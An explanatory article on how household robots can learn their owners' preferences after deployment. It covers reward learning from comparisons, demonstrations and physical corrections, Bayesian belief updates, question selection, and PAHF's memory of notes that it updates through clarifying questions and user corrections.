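# Household robots that learn from their owners' preferences after deployment

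## How a robot can learn what its owner wants

A household robot that learns after deployment leaves the factory with general skills and then changes its behaviour in response to the people in the household. The maker trains the general skills, usually on recordings of many robots in many rooms. Most robots stop learning after this training. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of human-shaped robots that keep learning in use, describes the normal practice as training the control software in advance and then freezing it.

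A robot that can't learn after deployment won't know how its owners like the table cleared after dinner. Every family wants the dirty plates gone, but one stacks them and another hates the scraping. A half-full glass may be rubbish, or someone may be coming back for it. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) lists tidying, cleaning, packing and loading as the chores where people's preferences typically differ, and its sample preference for a table is to lay everything flat instead of stacking it. The robot also lacks facts about the objects themselves. *EgoAsk* (2026) lists who owns a thing, where it belongs, when in the day someone uses it and what it means to them. In a dinner task from *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the robot must clear away a book, a remote control and a used cup. The task also uses a stored household record of one resident's usual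 meal (warmed beef, a knife and fork, fresh coffee), which data from other people's houses could not supply.

A preference in this sense constrains how the robot reaches a goal without changing the goal. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a set of 312 simulated tasks around that definition. When the instruction is to put a mug on the table, for example, the preference may be to keep the arm away from part of the table, to turn the handle outward, or, for a person who protects surfaces, to use a coaster. They tested vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. The models performed poorly when the preference was only stated in the instruction, and did better after further training on demonstrations of it. So telling the robot a preference is not always enough. The benchmark does not cover preferences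 that a robot would have to infer from weeks of living with someone.

### Policies and rewards

A robot's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what it senses into what it does. A reward function is a formula or model that scores behaviour so that the robot can choose what scores highest. Makers can write a reward function by hand, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that this is often as hard as solving the task itself. They add that a single true reward may not exist where people's judgements are subjective and inconsistent. The alternative is reward learning, which estimates the reward function from people's choices, corrections or demonstrations.

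As a simplified example, suppose a robot scores each way of clearing the dinner table by subtracting 0.75 points for each stacked plate and 0.5 for each minute of work. Plan A, carrying four plates one at a time, takes six minutes and scores −3. Plan B, stacking all four, takes two minutes and scores −4, so the robot carries the plates singly. Next door, nobody minds stacking, so the stacking penalty is zero. Plan A still scores −3 but plan B scores −1, so the same robot stacks the plates. The two homes differ only in the stacking penalty, which reward learning estimates from how each family behaves.

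### What each kind of feedback reveals

People give many different kinds of evidence about what they want. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating all of it as choice. To learn from a choice, the robot needs to know which options the person had and what robot behaviour each one corresponds to. For example, a person can press the robot's off switch or leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to whatever the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone corresponds to the whole movement the robot had planned. If someone presses the switch while the robot is carrying a gravy boat over the carpet, that is evidence that they preferred the robot to stand still rather than finish the movement, and the robot can use this evidence the next time it does the same task.

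A preference comparison, in which the owner says which of two behaviours is better, fits the scheme most directly. It takes the owner little effort but gives the robot little information. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If both routes end at the goal, the owner's choice between them gives the robot information about the rug but not about the goal.

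A demonstration reveals more, because the person has implicitly chosen one way of doing the job over all others, but it is also harder to give. Robot trainers usually collect demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, considers this inaccessible to ordinary users. They would rather clear the table themselves while the robot watches, but then the robot has to work out how to move its gripper from the movements of a human hand. One method Bıyık describes tracks the hand in the video and searches the robot's past recordings for movements of a similar shape.

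Owners can correct a robot while it is working or just after. When someone pushes the arm away from the table's edge, the robot can smoothly adjust the rest of its planned path to fit the push and treat the new path as better than the original. The timing of a correction also matters, since people often step in before anything has gone wrong. In Bıyık's model, the chance that a person intervenes rises with how much better their own action would be than the one they expect from the robot, minus the effort of intervening. A correction may come late only because the owner was busy, for example carrying a baby.

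An owner can rate a robot with a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up. Jeon and colleagues note that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a 3 means something different after a week of broken glasses than after a week of perfect service.

Spoken remarks can apply to more situations than any other kind of feedback. Metz and colleagues, whose running example is a newly installed household robot, distinguish judgments ("I did not like the way you cleaned that"), instructions (use a different cleaner), and rules (wooden surfaces always need the special cleaner). Only the rule covers furniture that the robot has not yet touched. The robot also has to interpret what the owner says. It could obey "Don't break the glasses" by leaving every glass on the table, and it avoids that reading only if it considers that an owner who wanted nothing done would have said so.

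Metz and colleagues allow that a person's lack of reaction can count as agreement. Bıyık's method treats it as mild positive feedback, but only if the person is present and able to step in. That condition is hard to meet in a home, where a robot usually gets no reaction because nobody is in the room.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared these signals by measuring how many candidate reward functions remained after a given amount of feedback. With five items of each kind, demonstrations eliminated the most candidates and emergency stops the fewest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons eliminated the most. Jeon and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that demonstrations were the best thing to ask for early on, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustment. Comparing five of each is an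 odd choice for a household, though, because a demonstration takes minutes and a stop takes a second.

Larian and colleagues also showed that unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If the cups in one kitchen are always the items nearest the sink, the robot can't tell from any amount of feedback there whether its owner wants cups cleared first or the nearest items cleared first. If the family moves the table so that something else is nearest the sink, the two rules lead to different choices, and feedback can distinguish them.

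### The Bradley–Terry model

People are not consistent, so a learner that treated each answer as final would soon contradict itself. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B from the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two behaviours, and exp is the exponential function. For the family that dislikes stacking, A scored −3 and B scored −4, a difference of 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the chance of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The family will therefore pick the stacked plates about one time in four, even when its preferences haven't changed. A learner starts from the family's actual answers and favours the reward functions that make those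 answers likely.

Only the difference between two behaviours' scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Larian and colleagues, like Jeon and colleagues, also multiply the difference by a number, β, that represents how reliably the person chooses. With β at 0.5, a difference of 1 gives the better option only a 62% chance of being chosen, but with a very large β the person chooses it almost every time. Comparisons reveal only the product of β and the difference, so the robot cannot distinguish someone who cares a little and answers carefully from someone who cares a lot and answers while distracted.

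The model is also only one guess about how people choose. Bıyık's group has tried alternatives from behavioural economics that include human biases. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, adaptation can produce a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### Where the learning is kept

What a robot has learned about a household can sit in four places. The table compares them for the family that dislikes stacked plates.

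| Place | Example | Speed of change | Can the owner inspect it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | "Never stack plates", switched on in an app | Immediate | Yes | Switch it back |
| Preference memory | A stored note: "Dislikes the noise of stacking" | One remark | Yes, if the maker displays the notes | Delete or rewrite the note |
| Reward function | A higher cost for each stacked plate | Usually several answers or corrections | Sometimes: a short formula is readable, a neural network is not | Remove the feedback and estimate again, or outweigh it with new feedback |
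| Policy's weights | A trained habit of lifting plates singly | Minutes to hours of training | Only by watching the robot | Restore an earlier copy, losing whatever the robot learned since |

A setting can change a robot's physical behaviour, including how much force it uses. Nguyen and colleagues describe a humanoid whose policy takes a force limit as an input, so the limit can be changed without retraining. At 5 newtons the robot can hold a balloon, and at 15 it can help a person stand up. The researchers conclude that preferences supplied this way are easy to reverse and inspect, and that a wrong preference about force is a safety problem as well as an annoyance.

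A preference memory is a set of notes about a user that the robot consults before acting, again with no retraining. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) instructs a simulated home robot to search its notes when a task involves personal taste, and to ask the user when a request contains a word such as "favorite" or could refer to several objects. A note helps only if the robot's policy can follow it. The models that Li and colleagues tested would probably have gained little from a note about mug handles, since they had trouble following the same words in the instruction itself.

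Changing a reward function affects the robot's movements only after a planner or a training run has used the new scores. But the owner, or at least an engineer, may be able to understand the reward function. Nguyen and colleagues single out rewards written as program code, which people can read, compare line by line and keep in numbered versions.

The policy's weights are the numbers inside its neural network, often billions of them, and changing them can give the robot a skill that no note could. This training can also be quick. Bıyık reports a method that learned long, complex tasks in under four minutes from a single demonstration by hand. But new training can overwrite old skills. An update may improve performance overall and still remove a rarely used behaviour that safety depends on, so Nguyen and colleagues want people to keep the ability to pause learning and return to a version known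 to be good. None of the four places has a built-in way to detect preference drift, a change over time in what the person wants.

### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

Manufacturers can call any of this personalisation. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of robots that tailor themselves to people, uses three different terms, depending on who starts the change and whether the robot keeps a model of the person.

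In customisation, the owner picks a voice or a notification schedule from a fixed set of options, and the choice stands until the owner changes it. This is transparent, but it puts the work on the owner and suits people with the time and confidence to go through menus. In adaptation, the robot itself responds to circumstances, such as by lowering its voice in a noisy room or turning to face whoever is speaking, and it need not remember anyone. In personalisation, the robot also takes the initiative, but it relies on a lasting model of one individual, which it infers and keeps revising. For example, a switch that forbids stacking is customisation, slowing down because the table is crowded is adaptation, and working out from three weeks of winces that the owner hates the noise is personalisation.

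Andriella and colleagues describe these as regions of a continuum, not a strict taxonomy. Real products mix them, and an owner's deliberate correction falls between the user's control and the robot's inference. The terms are still useful when a company advertises a robot that "learns your home", because a menu of options and a private model of each resident raise quite different questions about control and privacy.

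### One home or every home

What a robot learns can stay on that robot, or it can go into a shared model that is trained on data from many homes and sent back to all of them. The case for sharing is that any single robot meets only a small part of the range of rooms, objects and mishaps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and the shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that 96 robots raised their success rate at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. Operators in that experiment reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

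Neither experiment taught the robots what any particular owner prefers. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, so stacking the plates and carrying them one at a time both score 1. The Bradley–Terry model then gives each method an even chance of being preferred, although a real family would tell them apart at once. Pooling data suits skills on which all owners agree, such as not dropping the plate. If a preference about stacking were pooled in the same model, it would either be averaged out or be applied in the homes of people who never asked for it.

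Federated learning lets robots in different homes learn from one another without sharing their raw data. Each robot trains its own copy of the model and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on large pretrained models, describes a navigation system that treats each house as a separate site in this way, so images, instructions and records of movement stay at home. But the changes sent to the server still reflect what the robot has learned, and an owner who resets the robot does not remove them from a model that other homes have already received. *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026) also warns that performance can fall when the data differ from site to site, as data about preferences are bound to.

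### Questions for each case

Four questions apply to every case that follows. The first is who gives the feedback, which may be the owner, a child, a guest, a paid operator or a program that imitates a user. The second is which of the four places in the table changes, and whether the change stays in one home. The third is what limits the change. A hard constraint rules out an action however highly the reward scores it, and without one, enough feedback could in principle give any behaviour a high score. The fourth is who was tested. Li and colleagues, for instance, asked 15 people how plausible the preferences in their study were in real life and got an average of 8.35 out of 10. That is fair support for the choice of preferences, but it doesn't show how any of the 15 would get on with a robot that had learned them.

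## A robot arm that learns from comparisons and corrections

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at several American universities worked out how a robot arm could estimate one person's reward function from a few answers, pushes and demonstrations. The robots mostly carried cups and reached around obstacles in a laboratory. The methods are relevant to homes because they need little input from the owner. One study used a demonstration and 15 questions, and another used just six pieces of feedback.

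Most of this work begins by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a property of a movement that the robot can measure, such as its speed, its distance from people or the height at which the arm carries a cup. Engineers write the list of features in advance. The robot then estimates a weight for each one, which represents how much this particular owner cares about it. With two features, the reward of a path is

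R(path) = w₁ × speed + w₂ × clearance

where clearance is the distance the arm keeps from people. Everything the robot can learn about its owner has to fit into w₁ and w₂. That makes learning quick, but an owner who cares about something else has no weight to express it.

### Updating a belief about the owner

The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each pair of weights that might be right, and revises it with Bayes' rule after every answer. For each pair, it uses the Bradley–Terry model to calculate the chance that an owner with those weights would have given that answer, then multiplies the pair's old probability by that chance. Finally, it divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

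Suppose a robot can carry a mug to the sofa along two paths, and it rates each path's speed and clearance from people on a scale from 0 to 1. Path A is fast but passes close to people (speed 1.0, clearance 0.2). Path B is slower and gives them more room (speed 0.6, clearance 0.8). The robot considers three kinds of owner, all equally likely at first. It asks the real owner which path is better, and the owner answers "B".

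| Kind of owner | Weights (speed, clearance) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of answering "B" | Belief after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.231 | 0.139 |
| Cautious | (0, 3) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.858 | 0.516 |
| Balanced | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.574 | 0.345 |

The three chances add up to 1.664, and 0.858 divided by 1.664 is 0.516, so the probability that the owner is cautious rises from one in three to slightly more than half. The probability that the owner is hurried drops to 14%. The probability that the owner is balanced hardly changes, because someone with balanced weights finds the two paths almost equally good and could easily have picked either.

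If the robot asks again and the owner now answers "A", the probabilities become 0.33 for hurried, 0.22 for cautious and 0.45 for balanced. Contradictory answers are still evidence, because a person who wavers between these two paths probably likes them about equally. Real systems consider a continuous range of weights instead of three candidates, so they approximate the belief with a random sample of possible weights and do the same arithmetic for each.

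### Choosing the next question

An owner will answer only a limited number of questions. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the system generate its own pairs of movements and ask about the pair that would remove the most volume from the set of possible weights. They tested it on driving, not on an arm, and it learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions. They then tested it with people.

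In the mug example, an answer of "B" leaves 55% of the robot's belief, the average of the three chances in the table, before the robot rescales it. That answer therefore removes 45%, while an answer of "A" removes 55%. The robot can't know the answer in advance, so it uses the smaller figure as the question's score and looks for a question with a higher one.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that this score reaches its maximum when the two paths in a question are identical. Owners are then equally likely to give either answer, whatever their preferences, so each answer removes half of the belief but teaches the robot nothing. In practice the search usually stops at some other question, but often one that people struggle to answer. In their example, a robot unsure how fast to move asks whether its owner would like it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1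 metres per second.

They proposed maximising information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the robot already knew the owner's weights

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the owner, whichever kind it is, would answer without hesitation. For the three owners above, the two measures compare like this:

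| Question | Belief removed, at least | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical paths | 50% | 0 bits |
| Path A or path B | 45% | 0.21 bits |
| Fastest and closest path, or slowest and widest | 50% | 0.48 bits |

Volume removal rates the useless question as highly as the best one, and above the reasonable question in the middle.

Bıyık and colleagues tried both methods on 15 people in simulations and 12 people with a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in every setting. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The researchers skipped that comparison on the real arm because it required too much computation, so there is no evidence that the questions led to better results there. They also had participants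 rank the features beforehand to keep their answers consistent, a step an owner at home wouldn't take.

The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, such as for the owner's time, the robot should stop once the penalty for even the best remaining question exceeds the information it is expected to bring. The researchers proved that this is the optimal stopping point for their method. Someone still has to decide how much of an owner's time one bit of information is worth, and in the experiments the researchers tuned the penalty on simulated users.

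### Reading a push on the arm

Robot arms have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so someone who wants it to carry a cup lower has to hold it down the whole way. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) argued that people usually push an arm because it is doing something wrong. In that case the push is evidence about the reward, and the robot should use it before the movement is over.

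Once their robot has bent the rest of its planned path to fit the push, it shifts its weights by the difference between the two paths' features:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

The number α sets how much a push changes the robot's weights. Suppose the mug robot starts with the hurried weights, (3, 0), and is following path A when someone pushes the arm away. The bent path has a speed of 0.9 and a clearance of 0.6. With α at 5, the speed weight falls by 0.5 and the clearance weight rises by 2, which gives (2.5, 2). Path B now scores 3.1 and path A 2.9, so a single push has made the robot prefer path B. It replans at once and finishes the movement with the new weights.

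This robot keeps a single best estimate of its owner's preferences instead of a probability distribution over possible preferences, because computing the full distribution is too slow to do during a movement. It therefore has no measure of uncertainty, and so no basis for deciding when to ask a question.

Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, tried the method on an arm with seven joints. Each task began with a deliberate fault in which the arm tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Participants corrected each fault twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm that gave way and then went back to its plan. They pushed the learning arm for less time and with less total force, and its movements came closer to the target. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at an average of 5.10 for the learning arm and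 1.70 for the other. But they found the learning arm no more predictable (4.70 against 4.90), and one participant said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

Those are large effects for a study of ten people. But the experimenters had chosen the target movements and shown them to the participants, so the study measured how well people could teach a goal that someone else had set. The robot also had only two features to adjust in each task, its speed and whichever property was wrong. If it had more features, including tilt, a person pressing the arm down to lower a cup might also tilt the cup, and the robot would change its weight for tilt as well. A longer follow-up from the same group, *Physical interaction as communication* (2021), modifies the method to reduce such unintended learning.

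### Combining demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

A robot learns most from demonstrations at first and from comparisons later on, and people are often too clumsy with a remotely controlled arm for demonstrations to be enough. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) therefore combined the two in DemPref, a method they described in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. The robot forms a rough belief about the reward weights from one demonstration, then refines it with comparison questions. In their simulations, one demonstration and ten questions did as well as 20 to 35 questions alone. On the simulated arm, three demonstrations worked less well than one, which the researchers attributed to poor demonstrations that concentrated the belief on the wrong weights.

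They then asked 15 people to teach a Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each participant taught it once with five demonstrations, steering from a keyboard, and once with DemPref, using a single demonstration and 15 questions. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and more of them would choose it again. For both questions p was 0.02, so a result this lopsided would come up about one time in fifty if there were no real difference. Participants did not find DemPref easier to use. The computer needed about 45 seconds to produce each question, and several people complained about the wait.

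Many of the robots that had learned only from demonstrations never reached for the goal because they had put too much weight on avoiding the block. When a test placed the block closer to the arm than in training, the reward for reaching the goal no longer outweighed the penalty for going near the block. Palan and colleagues suspect that more varied training would have helped, but a family is unlikely to rearrange its kitchen several times to train a robot.

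Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), also puts demonstrations before comparisons. It restricts this way of mixing feedback to cases where the reward function stays the same over time and has a single peak. Preference drift breaks that condition, and pooling answers from two residents with opposite tastes probably does too.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, added corrections and removed the need for a list of features. Their reward function is a neural network that takes in the positions of the arm and the objects around it and outputs a score. All the feedback trains the network through comparisons:

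- For a demonstration, the computer makes slightly distorted copies of the movement and trains the network to score the original above them.
- For a correction, the corrected stretch of movement must score above the robot's own attempt and above distorted copies of the correction.
- For a comparison, the preferred movement must score above the rejected one and nothing else, since someone who picks the better of two bad movements hasn't endorsed it.

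The robot trains three such networks on the same feedback. When it needs to ask a question, it looks for two movements that the networks rank in opposite orders, each by a clear margin. It then plans its path directly from the learned scores instead of using reinforcement learning, whose trial and error could endanger a person standing next to the arm.

One reason to combine several kinds of feedback is that each has its own flaws. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach across a table. That person's demonstrations will all stop short, but the person can still say which of two full-length movements is better.

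The user study had 15 participants from a university campus, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup low over the table, keeping the arm away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each participant taught one task using four methods, giving each method six pieces of feedback. For the unified method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. It came closer to the ideal movement than two of the other methods on all three tasks. The third, which learns to copy what people do, was clearly worse only at keeping the arm away from the person. Participants thought the unified method learned best, but they didn't find it easier to teach, and their ratings showed no clear preference for mixing feedback types. With five people per task, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

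### When the list leaves something out

A list of features works only if it contains what the owner cares about. Suppose the owner of the mug robot doesn't care about speed or clearance and only wants coffee kept away from a laptop, which lies under path A. The owner answers "B" every time. The robot has no feature for laptops, so it fits the answers using the features it has. After five answers, it assigns an 88% probability to the owner being cautious, and more answers of the same kind will push that wrong estimate higher. If someone then moves the laptop under path B, the robot will carry the coffee over it.

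Mehta and Losey measured this problem with 500 simulated people, who gave different weights to the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. Each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. DemPref beat the neural network when its list included all three features. When one was missing, DemPref's movements got worse with more answers, and the network did better.

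Experiments on corrections, which used a real arm and simulated people, showed a similar pattern. With a complete list of features, the methods that relied on features did as well as the network or better. When the list included the arm's distance from the goal but not the tilt of a cup, one of these methods treated every correction as information about the goal.

One approach to the problem is to let the owner teach the robot the missing feature. Mehta and Losey tested a method that first collects ten demonstrations of the feature itself and then estimates its weight as usual. It did worse than the network at keeping a cup upright and at avoiding a laptop, even though the ten demonstrations did not count towards its limit of 20 inputs. Another approach is to use the network, which needs no list of features. Engineers who know some of the relevant features can still feed them into the network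 as extra inputs, so a manufacturer could include speed and distance from people and let the network learn the rest.

The network reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it can learn only from what its inputs contain. If the inputs are the positions of objects, feedback can't teach the robot to take special care with a grandmother's cup, because any other cup in the same place would produce the same input. A network that can learn almost any preference can also learn a dangerous one, and Mehta and Losey say they can't guarantee safe behaviour unless designers limit where and how fast the arm may move. The evidence on missing features comes entirely from simulated people whose rewards the researchers wrote, and real owners may not be able to name what the robot has missed.

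### Lighter feedback for larger models

Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, and adapting one to a new task typically takes hundreds of expert demonstrations. In a 2025 account of the research since DemPref, Bıyık says information-gain questions were ten times as data-efficient as volume removal and other methods of the time. He also acknowledges that comparisons can take too many rounds to be practical for ordinary users.

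Much of his group's work is about getting more information from each reply. In one version, the person indicates how much better the preferred movement is. In another, the robot asks whether the person would like more or less of some attribute, such as speed. People can also comment in their own words, such as by asking for larger slices when the robot cuts a dessert. Bıyık reports that learning from such comments took almost half the time of learning from comparisons, since people had to watch only one movement before replying. Someone who mentions the size of the slices and not the amount of syrup also shows that size matters more to them at that moment. Comments might also help with missing features, because the owner can name something that the engineers never listed. The robot still has to connect the words to something it can measure.

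Another method, ReWiND, produces a reward from a written instruction. It trains a model to watch a video of a robot and estimate how much of the instructed task is complete. It creates examples of failure for the model by playing parts of successful recordings backwards, because a robot that reaches for a cup and then retreats looks much like one that has dropped it. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with this reward made the existing policies five times better. The reward measures progress on whatever the instruction describes, so an owner who dislikes a noisy way of doing the job would have to say so in the instruction.

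### Whether preferences carry over between chores

All these methods would take far less effort if a robot could learn an owner's preferences on one chore and apply them to the rest. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera (2026) tested this at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. A news release from their publisher, ELSP, titled *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, describes the procedure. A participant demonstrated a chore, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher, and then adjusted the robot's version over several rounds. The robot then began another chore, such as closing the dishwasher, with the preferences it had already learned.

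Participants chose from movements on a Pareto front, the set of options that can't improve on one objective, such as smoothness, without getting worse on another. The researchers first checked their assumptions with ten people who had a limited choice of movements, then gave 20 people an interface for exploring the whole range. Unlike the participants in the cup-carrying studies, these people chose according to their own preferences.

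Their preferences varied by chore and by person. The clearest difference between chores was in how smooth people wanted the movement to be. People also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations. This is a problem for any method that treats a demonstration as a near-perfect example of what the owner wants, including the first stage of DemPref. Comparisons don't depend on that assumption, because people judge the robot's movement rather than their own.

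Hertel and colleagues found that people shared some preferences and generally liked smooth, efficient movement. A maker could set that as the starting point and let each owner adjust it. The study used short tasks and a robot arm, so it's unclear whether people's preferences would overlap more on longer chores. If they don't, the teaching time adds up quickly. Palan and colleagues needed a person to spend about 30 minutes teaching one reaching task. At that rate, an owner with 20 chores would spend ten hours teaching the robot.

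## An assistant that remembers what each user has told it

Owners can state many of their preferences faster than they can demonstrate them. Telling a robot that the blue mug is for coffee takes a few seconds, and a robot with a preference memory can use that information the same day. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* describes a system with this kind of memory, PAHF, which researchers at Meta, Princeton and Duke released in February 2026. PAHF keeps plain-language notes on each user, asks a question when the notes don't settle a request, and rewrites the notes when the user corrects it. It uses a large language model, a neural network trained on text, to do the reading and writing.

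### Turning examples into rules

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier robot that used written preferences for tidying. A language model was given a few examples of where one person keeps things and summarized them as a rule. For instance, if yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer and dark purple and black shirts go in the closet, the model wrote that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. It then assigned a pair of black socks to the closet. Without writing a summary first, it assigned them to the drawer, which is a sensible place for socks but doesn't match this person's preference.

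The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios with objects that were not among the examples. The model chose the right place for 91.2% of these objects when it used a summary of the examples, 78.5% when it used the examples alone, and 45.6% when it used only common sense. With summaries written by a person, it reached 97.5%, so most of the errors it made with its own summaries came from poor summarizing.

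The rules also made the robot's vision easier. It only had to decide, for example, whether a sock counted as light or dark clothing. It chose the right category for 95.5% of the objects it photographed, compared with 52.3% when it had to pick from the names of all the objects in the tests. The robot, which had wheels and one arm, put away 85.0% of 240 objects in a test room. In about half of its failures, the overhead cameras never found the object.

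Wu and colleagues also surveyed 40 people from their own institutions. These people preferred TidyBot's placements to those of the best alternative method 46.9% of the time, preferred the alternative 19.1% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. They were judging how well the placements fitted invented preferences, not their own. TidyBot took all its examples before it began cleaning and had no step for changing a rule later, for example if its owner bought a bigger closet.

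### How PAHF reads and writes its notes

PAHF stores each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. Notes on similar subjects have similar numbers. When a request arrives, PAHF compares it with that user's notes, retrieves the closest few, and has the language model pick out what matters for the task. If the request is still ambiguous, PAHF asks the user a question and stores the answer before it acts.

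The user can object after the action. The language model first checks whether the reply contains personal information, so that "Thank you" doesn't become a note, and then condenses the reply into a short sentence. If this sentence is similar enough to an existing note, the model merges the two, and the result replaces the old note. Otherwise PAHF adds the sentence as a new note.

The researchers illustrate the loop with a user called Kate, who asks for a drink on three days:

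| Day | Kate's request | Relevant note | What the robot does | What Kate tells it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her favourite drink | None | Asks which drink that is, then brings Coke | Her favourite is Coke |
| 2 | A drink, because she is sleepy | Her favourite drink is Coke | Brings Coke | She prefers tea when sleepy |
| 3 | A drink to wake her up | She prefers tea when sleepy | Brings tea | She now prefers coffee when sleepy |

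On day 2, the robot applied a true note too widely, but Kate's tastes hadn't changed. Only day 3 is an example of preference drift. On both days, the robot had a note that seemed to answer the request, so it had no reason to ask.

### Why it needs both questions and corrections

A robot that learns only by asking questions fails on day 3. Its note about tea makes the request seem clear, so it brings tea without asking and never learns about the coffee. More memory wouldn't help, because its records would be the same whether Kate had changed her mind yesterday or a year ago.

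The researchers prove this. Suppose a robot chooses between two drinks for someone whose preference switches once, at a random moment in a series of requests. If the robot never uses corrections, it will on average bring the wrong drink at least a quarter of the time, whatever strategy it follows.

A robot that learns only from corrections can bring the right drink after one mistake, but it has to guess whenever it hasn't yet learned a preference, and its owner has to put up with the wrong guesses. The robot could have avoided the mistake by asking "Coke or tea?" on the first day.

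For a robot that does both, the researchers prove this bound on the expected number of mistakes:

expected mistakes = O(K + γ × T × m⁻ᵏ)

Here T is the number of requests, K is the number of times the user's preferences change, and γ is the share of requests that are ambiguous. The robot may ask up to k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question has m possible answers. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor.

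The first term, K, allows one mistake for each change in preferences, after which the user corrects the robot. The second covers ambiguous requests, and asking more questions reduces only this term. A well-chosen question with three possible answers cuts the chance of a mistake to a third, and a second such question cuts it to a ninth. Suppose someone makes 300 requests, 60 of them ambiguous, and changes preferences four times. If the constant is 1, the bound is 4 + 60/3 = 24 mistakes with one question per ambiguous request, and about 11 with two.

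The proof assumes that users answer truthfully, object to every mistake and make clear what they wanted instead. But Kate might well drink the tea without comment, which would leave the old note in place. The bound also assumes that a single correction fixes everything that changed. That fits a new favourite drink, but someone who becomes vegan changes dozens of preferences at once and may have to correct the robot separately about milk, butter and honey.

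### Forty simulated users

The researchers tested PAHF on 40 simulated users, each played by a language model with a written list of preferences. The lists covered nine subjects, including drinks, snacks and storage, and had many exceptions. One user, Alex, normally wants black coffee, but wants herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. The researchers made the preferences unusual so that the robot couldn't guess them from common sense.

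The test had four phases, with 30 household scenarios per user in each. PAHF first learned from questions and corrections, going through the scenarios several times. It then faced new scenarios with no feedback and had to rely on its notes. The researchers next reversed the users' preferences, so that a drowsy Alex now wanted an energy drink, and repeated both phases. The table gives the share of tasks that each version of the system got right in the two phases without feedback:

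| Version | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the users' preferences changed, the version that only asked questions did worse than the one with no memory at all. It had filled its memory with confidently worded notes, stopped asking, and kept acting on preferences they no longer had. The version with no memory improved, probably because reversing an unusual preference often produces an ordinary one, such as wanting an energy drink when drowsy.

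Once the system could take corrections, letting it ask questions as well added only 2.6 percentage points to the final score before the change and 0.5 after it. These gaps are about as large as the measurement uncertainty. Questions helped more during learning, when the versions that could ask got far more tasks right on their first attempt. An owner would therefore get fewer wrong drinks in the first week and about the same service afterwards.

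A stronger language model raised the full system's scores to 82.3% before the change and 78.8% after it. The questions-only version still fell from 52.8% to 35.1%, so a more capable model didn't solve the problem of outdated notes. But in a separate online shopping test, the questions-only version rose from 34.4% to 56.0% after the change, possibly because a product has several features to ask about, so the notes rarely made further questions seem unnecessary.

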